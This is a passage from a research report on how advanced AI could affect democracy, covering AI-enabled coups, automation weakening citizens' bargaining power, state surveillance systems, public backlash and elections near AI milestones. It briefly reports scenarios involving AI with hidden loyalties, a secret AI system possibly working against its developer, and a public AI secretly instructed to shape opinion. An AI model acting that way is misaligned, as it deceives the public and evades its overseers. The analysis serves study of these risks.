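| Whom the army's autonomous systems obey | Many officers, each with a small group, under legal review | The head of state directly | A leader can enforce an illegal order without soldiers |
| Who can use the strongest AI | All major parties, auditors and the developer's staff | A few officials or executives | One side outplans everyone who could stop it |
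| Who inspects AI before the state buys it | Independent auditors with full access | Only the developer | A hidden loyalty enters the army or a ministry |
| How many developers supply the state | Two or more, which monitor each other | One | One flaw or hidden loyalty affects every system |

The four decisions influence one another, so they suit a timeline better than a scenario set that requires independent axes. Access to the strongest AI is a natural first branch, because it can determine who has the skill to inspect the other systems and who has the political advantage when the army chooses its rules of command.

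"Arms Race", by Özcan and colleagues, could be written in two versions with only a small change to its secret AI program. Only the president's staff would get the AI systems in one version, while members of Congress from both parties and outside auditors would get the same systems in the other. Both versions would then reach the same crisis over Taiwan, in which the president demands autonomous weapons that obey the White House directly. Readers could compare how many people are able to object, and whether any of them have advice as good as the president's.

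Scenarios also need to include failed attempts, since about half of past coups failed. A president might gain control of the AI systems but misjudge the officers, or two companies' systems might give the army conflicting assessments of who was winning. If the attempt failed, the new government would have to decide whether to keep the systems the plotters had used, perhaps while a foreign rival was still arming.

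## How automation could reduce a state's dependence on its citizens

Unlike a coup, automation could weaken a democracy without anyone intending it. States have long needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to grant them rights. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, rulers would have less reason to do so. Citizens would lose bargaining power, and the elections and courts that depend on it might later weaken.

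### Why rulers granted rights

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted. One explanation is that governments offered the vote in return for the large armies and higher taxes they wanted for war, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, so factory owners benefited from public schooling, which they might otherwise have opposed as redistribution. Owners who could move their capital abroad also had less to fear from voters, because a government that taxed them too heavily would drive them away.

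The evidence for these links is uneven. The benefits of schooling took decades to appear and were spread across all employers, so a single factory owner had little reason to support it. Von Knebel also finds little connection between democracy and how well armed a country's citizens are, which counts against the idea that rulers made concessions mainly because they feared revolt.

Rights can also outlast the reasons for granting them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 without taking away anyone's right to vote. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. But these examples come from states that still needed most of their other citizens. No modern state has been able to do without workers, taxpayers and soldiers at the same time, so there is no direct historical test.

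### Three versions of the argument

In 2016 Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk warned in *When the Robots Rise*, published in The National Interest, that automation could remove the middle class that democracy depends on. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a historical argument in 2021. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last 200. To explain this, he drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have little to lose by it and much to lose by refusing. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from elections, because voters can divide up a landowner's estate more easily than a car factory. It also brought crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains, which made unrest more damaging.

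Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt anyone in power, and machines could suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since most voters would live on welfare payments and might demand a much larger share of the wealth. He thought there was roughly a four in five chance that, under certain conditions, a much smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years than today. A reader objected that Garfinkel had not counted how often trends that have lasted two centuries continue for much longer, and suggested an estimate closer to even odds.

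Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. Some are explicit, like voting. Others are implicit, because a state that needs people has to treat them tolerably well even when it doesn't ask for their opinion. They concentrate on three things that citizens supply:

- Taxes on work, which give a government a reason to educate people and keep them productive.
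- Soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse to act against it.
- Officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they apply the law.

States would automate all three for ordinary reasons. AI could be cheaper and faster than officials, it would not build its own power base, and governments that refused it might fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country in which politicians still vote on laws but rely on AI to recommend which laws to pass, advise on how to write them and explain existing law. Elections continue but have less and less effect on what the government does. The government would then lose little by restricting civil liberties.

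In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and that AI that replaces workers would end that return. Parents may always prefer human teachers, they argue, but this won't keep schools open if nobody with money has a reason to fund them.

The three versions end differently. In Garfinkel's, an elite rules over a population it no longer needs, which V-Dem would probably classify as an autocracy. Drago and Laine expect power to lie with the states and companies that control AI. Kulveit and colleagues think even the people at the top could lose control as institutions come to serve goals that no person chose. V-Dem's four classes don't cover such a regime, because they describe how people rule other people.

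*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. This matters because a gradual loss would give voters years to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation, so voters would become less able to object over the same period. This is plausible, but it depends on how quickly companies gain that influence. If a government lost an election over unemployment in 2029, its successor might slow automation well before citizens had lost the power to make it do so.

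### What oil states show

All three versions can be compared with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes on their citizens' work. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its army and leading families, and citizens who pay little tax have a weaker claim to be consulted. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect states that live on taxes from AI to behave similarly.

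Resource-rich states don't all leave their citizens poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and whose ruler had also held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the regime, since rulers who fear revolt have a reason to share the money.

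Citizens' welfare can therefore improve without any gain in political rights. Omanis gained hospitals but not the power to remove their sultan. AI could likewise make everyone richer while citizens lose control of the government, and this loss would not show up in living standards. Drago and Laine add that the Omani outcome might not last under advanced AI, because a ruler who could detect every revolt early would no longer need to buy people off.

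Researchers disagree on whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it did, mainly by comparing countries with one another. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not become more autocratic as they came to rely more on resources. Some of their results suggested the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

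If Andersen and Ross are right, the important question is who receives the income from AI. A state that owns or heavily taxes its AI companies would resemble an oil state after nationalization. If private companies kept most of the profits, the state would have less money of its own, and citizens might have more to fear from the companies.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most of the countries it examined became less democratic after oil discoveries, but those that were already fairly democratic did not, which suggests that this order of events matters. This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would have their institutions in place before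 advanced AI arrives. But Norway still needed its citizens to staff its offices, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army, so its experience doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state no longer needs its citizens.

### Automation may not fill the treasury

Unlike oil, which makes a government rich without taxing its people, automation could leave a government short of money. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled the 27 European Union countries. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and an extra 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but a larger share of income goes to capital, which these countries tax less heavily than work. People also want more health care and education as they get richer. If public services keep pace with that demand, the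 government's deficit rises by nearly one percent of the economy's value added.

The deficit would instead fall by 1.5 percent of value added if the government held services at their present level. This assumes that voters accept no improvement while the economy grows by 14 percent. Bastani and colleagues also consider the case where foreign investors supply the extra capital. Much of the new income then leaves the country, and the deficit rises even if services are frozen. In a European democracy that ran its economy on American AI, citizens could lose their bargaining power without the state gaining the wealth of an oil state.

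A government therefore becomes a rentier state only if it raises taxes on capital or AI. Owners of capital might then gain political influence in exchange for their taxes, as taxpayers have in the past. The proposed token tax would also make the state more dependent on AI, even though its supporters want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". A state that pays everyone's income solves an economic problem, but it also gains power over the people it pays, who must then rely on elections to control it.

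### Six AI systems in democracies and autocracies

States already use AI to watch and sort their citizens, although they still need those citizens as workers and taxpayers. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six such systems in six countries. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked material and press investigations to trace ten stages of each system, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to oversight. They then looked for features that support six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or punishing people before they act.

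| System | Country and regime class | Purpose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Read license plates for police and private customers | Police give reasons for searches that are often too vague to audit |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Identify suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, with no dedicated regulation |
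| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detect welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants; the city abandoned it after audits |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy (used in Gaza) | Recommend military targets | Analysts reportedly checked each target for about 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Flag people to police in Xinjiang | Records religious practice and uses simple rules to decide on detention |
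| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Take payments by face in the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters, some before a protest had begun |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same harmful features in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected strong differences. These features included the merging of separate databases, weak rules and staff who ignored the safeguards. The American case shows how such features can arise without central control. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and many belong to businesses and neighborhood associations. Federal agencies can get around state laws that restrict data sharing because the data is shared informally. No single body runs the network, so none can easily shut it down.

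The comparison doesn't show that regime type is unimportant, because Sania and colleagues deliberately looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. Their cases suggest some restraint in democracies. Officials are confirmed to have dismantled only one system, SlimmeCheck, and the researchers found outside evaluations only for SlimmeCheck and the British vans. Six very different systems are also too few to support a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

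Lavender also shows that a state can depend less on human judgment without dismissing anyone. The analysts could in principle still have refused a target, but a 20-second check gave them little chance to do so. The Chinese system used advanced image recognition to collect data but only simple rules to decide whom to detain, and this combination was enough to make mass detention possible.

### Could such a regime last for centuries?

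Drago and Laine warn that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen". Laine argues in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI which replaces workers makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched. This is a claim about regime lock-in, in which a regime becomes so hard to remove that it lasts far longer than any before it.

Past regimes have ended in coups, revolts, succession disputes, economic failure and defeat in war. AI might make each less likely. Robotic forces would obey a dictator, as Aschenbrenner argued. Surveillance, including the facial recognition that Chinese police already buy, could help police find the organizers of a revolt early. A ruler could leave instructions for AI systems to carry out after his death. AI might also improve central planning and so prevent the kind of economic failure that weakened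 the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough information to run the economy well.

To make a regime very likely to survive a century, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including foreign enemies with AI of their own. Suppose, as a simple model, that a regime has a constant 4 percent chance of falling each year. It would last 25 years on average and have about a 2 percent chance of surviving a century. If coups and revolts made up half the risk and AI prevented all of them, the average would rise to 50 years and the chance of surviving a century to 13 percent. To raise that chance to about 90 percent, AI would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, a fortieth of its original level.

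This is one reason the most extreme scenarios involve a single power that rules the world. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes several routes to this outcome, including conquest, very effective propaganda, and surveillance that governments introduce against terrorists and never withdraw. He rates its severity as moderate to high but its plausibility as low, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. He describes these ratings as first impressions. Von Knebel suggests that a less extreme regime could also be long-lived, since an autocracy that provides good services, as some Gulf states do, could keep popular support without allowing elections.

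### How AI could strengthen democracy

AI could also make governments more useful and easier to influence. *AI and Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment study (George and Klaus, 2026), describes several projects, including Engaged California, which uses AI to help officials make sense of comments from large numbers of residents, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which helps people who disagree find common ground. AI can also help campaigns register voters and make public services quicker and easier to reach. Earlier digital services reduced corruption and widened access, so this hope has some basis.

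The benefits are hard to see so far. In a 2025 survey that George and Klaus cite, only 4 percent of Californians said that AI had significantly improved their access to government services, and 37 percent didn't know whether it had. Better services alone would not answer the concern that automation makes a state less dependent on its citizens, since Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated state to be efficient and perhaps even benevolent for a time. A tool for consulting citizens protects them only if the government has to act on what they say.

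Economic growth is a stronger counterargument. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to widen the gap between owners and highly skilled workers on one side and everyone else on the other, but he thinks higher productivity and democratic governments' ability to respond may offset much of the harm. However, according to research that von Knebel cites, economic development makes a country less likely to start becoming autocratic but doesn't help once the process has begun, and only about a fifth of democracies that start becoming autocratic avoid breakdown. An AI boom would therefore protect a healthy democracy better than one that was already backsliding.

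Workers may also do well for a while. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labor's share of income in twelve industrialized economies is above the level that would maximize wages, so technology that lowered the share could raise wages. Kulveit and colleagues also expect wages to rise at first, but then to collapse shortly before full automation. While wages were rising, voters would have little reason to demand safeguards, although they would still have the power to get them.

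Citizens who keep the vote can use it to tax the owners of AI and distribute the proceeds. Votes count equally whether or not the voters work, which is the main reason to doubt that political power must follow economic power. But in Garfinkel's account, elites would have more reason than ever to resist elections and less reason to fear the consequences of doing so. The outcome may depend on whether voters establish taxes and legal protections while employers and armies still need people.

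### Quantities a scenario could track

Scenario writers could track this process by the share of state revenue that comes from work and the size of the security workforce. Revenue from work includes income tax on wages and social security contributions from employees and employers. The table shows what could happen in a hypothetical country that taxes labor income at 40 percent, capital income at 20 percent, and nothing else.

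| Labor's share of national income | Revenue as a share of national income | Labor's share of revenue | Capital tax rate needed to keep revenue at 32% | Labor's share of revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 28% | 57% | 27% | 50% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% | 30% | 25% |

In the last row, the government has solved its budget problem but gets three quarters of its revenue from capital, about the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil. This would be less worrying if ordinary citizens owned much of that capital, for example through pension funds or a national fund like Norway's. A scenario should therefore specify who owns the capital as well as how heavily it is taxed.

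The number of soldiers, police and intelligence staff can fall because of budget cuts or a long peace, so a scenario would also need to say how much of their work machines had taken over. The number can also stay the same while staff lose their influence, as the Lavender analysts did. A better measure of dependence would be how many people would have to cooperate for the government to clear a large protest from the capital. If that number fell from 10,000 to 500 while labor's share of revenue fell from 75 to 50 percent, citizens would have lost much of their bargaining power even if every election had taken place on time.

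## Public backlash against AI and party realignment

While citizens still have bargaining power, they can use it against AI. A public backlash, meaning broad opposition to AI or the companies that build it, can push a government to regulate. It can also change who governs, and a leader who wins on public anger may not accept the limits of the office. A party realignment occurs when groups of voters change parties for good, usually over an issue that divides supporters of the same party.

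In scenarios that include a backlash, it usually has four steps. First, people have a grievance because they lose their jobs, distrust AI companies, blame a data center for their electricity bills or live through an AI accident. They then protest, parties take positions, and the winners of the next election change policy or, more rarely, the regime.

Public anger about AI is not enough on its own to shift an election. If 5 percent of voters choose mainly on AI, and 70 percent of them pick the party that promises stricter rules, that party's lead is 2 percentage points larger than if they had split evenly (0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3)). If 20 percent choose mainly on AI but both parties make the same promises, those voters may split evenly and leave the lead unchanged.

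### How scenarios use a backlash

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has the most detailed account. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, and 60 percent disapprove. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's secret new system may be working against the company. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

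The government responds by creating the oversight committee of officials and company leaders. In the slower ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure, and Congress sends payments to displaced workers. In February 2028 populists of every kind demand stricter controls, and in March the company's net approval is still about −20 percent. But every presidential candidate promises to provide a safety net, be tough on the company and beat China, so angry voters have few distinct options. In May both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. A treaty with China improves the public mood in the summer, and the vice president, who trailed badly in March, wins easily in November.

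In this story, public anger changes AI policy but doesn't realign the parties. It also doesn't give voters control, because the vice president dismisses his opponent's demand to put the strongest AI under Congress. In May 2028, the public gets access to a smaller superhuman system instructed to improve public sentiment around AI. A government that allowed this six months before an election would be using AI to shape the public opinion that is supposed to hold it to account.

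In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, AI is the biggest topic of the 2028 presidential race. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, data centers under construction cost twice as much as the American military budget, and the candidates face a choice among five plans, from a race to superintelligence under light rules to a worldwide shutdown. The government then adopts the plan that *AI 2040* recommends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes this. Later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI forecasting tools that voters trust supply the political will, and a "citizen's dividend" supports people who lose their jobs to AI, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033.

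One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that party competition would not work this way. If AI were the main issue, candidates would try to outdo one another, and a promise to take over the AI companies would be simpler and more popular than a treaty. This is a good objection because the voters in *AI 2040* have the same grievances as those who might elect a demagogue.

New Consensus, an American policy group, imagines a political outsider rising amid mass layoffs. In its scenario, layoffs are steady through 2026 and 2027, then reach several hundred thousand in most months of 2028. A video by a newcomer named Park gets a hundred million views in 48 hours and starts a presidential movement. The group also wrote *The Mission for America*, a ten-year plan for the president who takes office in 2029, so an outsider with a mandate suits its purpose. Outsiders can offer angry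 voters a choice when the parties do not, but they often lack a majority in the legislature. Alberto Fujimori lacked one when Peruvians elected him president in 1990, and he carried out a self-coup two years later.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists public trust as one of the factors that determine how widely people adopt AI. Public distrust could slow adoption without changing who holds power.

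### Evidence from industrial robots

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found in *Political Machinery* that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 election was significantly higher in local labor markets more exposed to robots, even after controlling for rival explanations such as trade and offshoring. They estimated exposure from the industries that employed people in each area and the robots those industries had installed. In their counterfactual, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not risen in the years just before the election.

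That conclusion requires only a small effect. Trump won the three states by about 78,000 votes out of some 13.9 million, so about 39,000 voters in the right places could have reversed the result by switching sides. Many other factors could have changed that many votes. The study also compares places, so it cannot show that the workers who were harmed by robots were the ones who changed their votes.

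In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied people in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because surveys do not show the former jobs of workers whom robots have already replaced, they estimated each person's exposure to robots from the occupations that person was likely to have held, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

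Both studies concern factory robots, and their results may not carry over to AI. In a 2022 review of research on workplace technology and politics, Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer found good evidence that routine workers, who lose the most from new technology, disproportionately support populist parties. They also found a large group of winners who support the status quo, and they warned that voters may blame the wrong cause for their losses. A worker who lost a job to a robot could easily blame imports or immigrants, as radical-right parties suggested. AI comes from well-known companies and executives, so voters may blame them directly and turn to whichever party promises to regulate them. This is a guess, because generative AI has been in wide use for only a couple of American elections, too few to repeat these studies with much confidence.

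### The United States after the 2026 midterms

Americans of both parties were already wary of AI. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and only about 10 percent of each were more excited than concerned. By Election Day in November 2026, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

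It is less clear how many people based their votes on AI. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Yet a few days before the vote, HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) described polls in which voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, but notes that it was not on Gallup's list of voters' top concerns when he wrote. Question wording may explain much of the gap, since people can call AI important when asked about it by name but not raise it themselves.

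Electricity costs were the first grievance to reach the ballot. Fortune (2025) found early signs of a backlash in the off-year elections of November 2025, when many local voters objected to data centers and linked them to higher household bills. *AI 2027* includes no such dispute; its protesters fear for their jobs. Texas, a center of the building boom, had a data-center pause in August 2026. Three months later it elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on unease about the facilities. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes similar campaigns in Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

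These victories do not prove a realignment. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Miller and colleagues also credit a strong national mood against that party, which carried Democrats to victory in South Carolina as well. A realignment would require the new voters to stay after the national mood changed.

The parties' leaders are more divided than their voters. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to stop states from setting their own limits on AI, while leading Democrats in Congress now promise to subpoena technology companies. Both parties are also divided internally. Industry money has gone to candidates from each, and a group that favors stricter rules helped a Democratic incumbent, Valerie Foushee, defeat a progressive challenger. The main legal question is whether a single federal law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked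 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on that question.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
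| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's success rate is inflated because many of its candidates had safe seats. It lost an expensive Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Its clearest success was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. But the writers of two other state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's support.

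HR News reports that, by The Intercept's count, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Money probably affects results more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot rely on party labels. Spending there can therefore influence which positions the parties offer even when it cannot change what the public thinks.

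Some people in the industry now want a slower pace too. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. An Anthropic researcher resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. Such statements make it harder to dismiss worried voters as uninformed. Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network that month, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

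### Three ways a backlash can end

Suppose that in spring 2028, with unemployment already rising, a faulty AI agent stops payments at several large banks for four days. Events could then unfold in three ways, and the public is equally angry in all of them.

In one scenario, the parties argue about specific rules, and after the election Congress requires developers to test their systems and pay for the damage they cause. A court strikes down one clause, and the government obeys. The next Congress can tighten or loosen the law. This would be an ordinary democratic response, but it depends on legislators knowing enough to write the rules. The election of Wiener and Rutinel makes this scenario somewhat more likely.

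In another scenario, a candidate claims that Congress and the courts are protecting the AI companies and promises to seize them on the first day in office. After winning, the new president does so and ignores a court order to give them back. Most voters approve, because the order protects companies they hate. Bermeo noted that executive aggrandizement often has this kind of popular support. The president now controls the systems that voters feared and can use them against opponents, following the legal route to power that Forethought describes.

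The studies of robots give this version some support, since the people most exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy. But a vote for a radical party is not a change of regime, and most of the European countries studied by Anelli et al. remained democracies while such parties grew. Including recession also did not improve the forecasts by Goldstone's team. A scenario that takes this path needs a reason why courts, parties and officials failed to stop the president.

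In the remaining outcome, the government pays people and the anger subsides, roughly as in *AI 2027*. The think tank Third Way wants better training and a stronger safety net for workers, paid for by those who profit most from AI. Such help could be good policy whatever happens to regulation. But payments alone do not change who controls AI, and they make people more dependent on the state. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) found that election-year competition had produced many proposals for workers but no coherent plan. Without one, quick payments would be attractive in a crisis.

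All three outcomes could begin with the same protests and approval ratings. The parties' promises, and who gains power from the first measures, would distinguish the outcomes sooner than polls about AI would.

| Outcome | What candidates promise | First measures | Who gains control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic regulation | Competing rules for developers | Laws that courts can enforce and later majorities can change | Agencies that answer to the legislature |
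| Strongman | Punishment of named companies, and blame for courts or Congress | Decrees, and defiance of the first adverse ruling | The president |
| Bought off or faded | Similar payments from every candidate | Payments without new duties for developers | Nobody new |

The midterms fit the first row best so far, because the main dispute is about which laws should apply. But Trump can veto federal rules until January 2029, so the new Democratic House majority will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to regulate them. If Congress has passed nothing by the 2028 campaign, an outsider could use that failure to argue against Congress itself.

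## Elections that fall close to AI milestones

Americans will elect their next president on November 7, 2028, and the winner will take office on January 20, 2029. Several forecasts and company targets put major advances in AI near those dates. Rulers can lawfully lose power in an election, so an unfair advantage from AI, or a dispute over who commands it, could do more damage then than at other times.

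### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher; primary elections under way |
| Mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder |
| November 7, 2028 | Election Day |
| December 13, 2028 | Deadline for states to certify their electors |
| December 19, 2028 | The Electoral College votes |
| January 6, 2029 | Congress counts the electoral votes |
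| January 20, 2029 | The new president's term begins at noon |
| 2030 | Superintelligence arrives if governments do not intervene, according to *AI 2040* |

OpenAI's own March 2028 target, most recently stated in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is a plan with no stated probability. Forecasts for an automated coder do include probabilities, but they change quickly. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Over three months, their medians shifted by several times the gap between mid-2028 and the election. The project's next update moved the dates slightly closer again. Its forecasters also disagree. Kokotajlo's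 intuition is 2027 or perhaps 2028, while a colleague expects a later date and calls the disagreement "a pure vibes-level difference".

A rough calculation shows what such a forecast implies for the election. Suppose an automated coder has even odds of arriving by July 1, 2028, and its monthly chance of arriving, if it hasn't yet, stays constant from October 2026. There is a 57 percent chance that it exists by Election Day, a 3 percent chance that it arrives between the election and the inauguration, and a 40 percent chance that it arrives later. Voters will therefore more probably choose a president when the technology already exists, or choose the president who will be in office when it arrives, than see it arrive between the election and the inauguration.

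Automating coding also does not mean that AI can give superhuman campaign advice. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027 and, in the slower ending, superintelligence follows about a year later. If the coder instead arrived in mid-2028, the same interval would put superintelligence in the second half of 2029, a few months into the new president's term. If both parties believed this, each would have more reason than usual to fear losing.

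### The campaign in *AI 2027*

Superintelligence arrives sooner in *AI 2027*, in April 2028, seven months before the vote. The oversight committee that controls it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. To stop members from using the AI to plot against one another, the committee lets all of them read everyone's logs, so no member can ask for campaign advice in secret.

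In March 2028 the members argue about what help to allow. Some say that a sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, and others reply that rival candidates could claim the same. They decide to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because any member could go to the press. When the question returns in September, the vice president leads by five points and few members support the opponent. Enough of them still vote to keep the election fair, so the opponent gets the same help with speeches and the same advice on crises. The AI Futures Project does not give a count for this vote or name the vice president. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), JD Vance, the actual vice president, has read *AI 2027*.

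Equal access still leaves the president's side with advantages. A president can act on good advice, whereas a challenger can only make promises. No opponent could have signed the story's treaty with China, for example. The rule also covers only the two major parties, so an outsider like Park, the newcomer in New Consensus's scenario, would get no access. The public AI's instructions to improve people's opinion of AI, which the government keeps secret, also favor the vice president.

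### If the committee had voted the other way

If a majority of the committee decided in September to help only the vice president, the minority would see this in the logs at once and could tell Congress or the press. The AI Futures Project thinks a divided committee would protect democracy. Congress could do little if every AI system in the government, the army and industry opposed it, but a split committee would not put all of them on one side.

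A majority that wanted to keep its secret would therefore have to remove the dissenters first. Under the committee's rules, the full committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behavior. If that means every member, a single dissenter could block a rewrite. But the president could dismiss most of the officials on the committee, since cabinet members serve at his pleasure. A sudden change in membership in the autumn of 2028 would be one of the few signs of trouble that outsiders could see.

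If the decision stayed secret, the election would look normal. States would count the votes correctly and certify the results on time, and V-Dem's experts would have no fraud to record. If someone leaked the decision after the vote, the losing candidate would have a good reason not to concede. Judges and members of Congress would have to settle the dispute while their best source of advice was an AI that the accused committee controlled.

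In an appendix, the AI Futures Project concedes that a fair election in 2028 would not settle who rules. A committee with this much power would eventually have to give up its control of AI or use that control to end democracy, and the project finds both outcomes plausible. It adds that the real struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of public view, because the AI could already have foreseen it.

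The story also leaves out the hardest case, in which the opponent wins after demanding that Congress control the AI. The outgoing president and his allies would have 74 days before the handover. The AIs in the story think at 40 times human speed, so each could do about eight years of work in that time. In the other ending, where the company races ahead, the account of 2028 mentions no presidential election.

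### The election in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, the election comes before superintelligence, so the winner can still change course. The scenario assumes the winner chooses well. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explained on Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they naturally would.

The scenario therefore doesn't show whether the plan would survive a disputed election result. In Alexander's account, trustworthy AIs would eventually control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. That safeguard would arrive around 2040, about eleven years after the 2029 handover.

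### Exercises on a disputed election

Specialists have rehearsed disputed elections that did not involve AI. In June 2020 a group of former officials and academics ran four exercises, described in the Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020). The 67 players included former governors, campaign staff and journalists. Seven teams played the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. A team could attempt any move, the other teams argued about whether it would work, and referees decided with the help of dice. The four starting scenarios were an unclear result, a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow Biden win, and a Donald Trump win in the Electoral College but not the popular vote.

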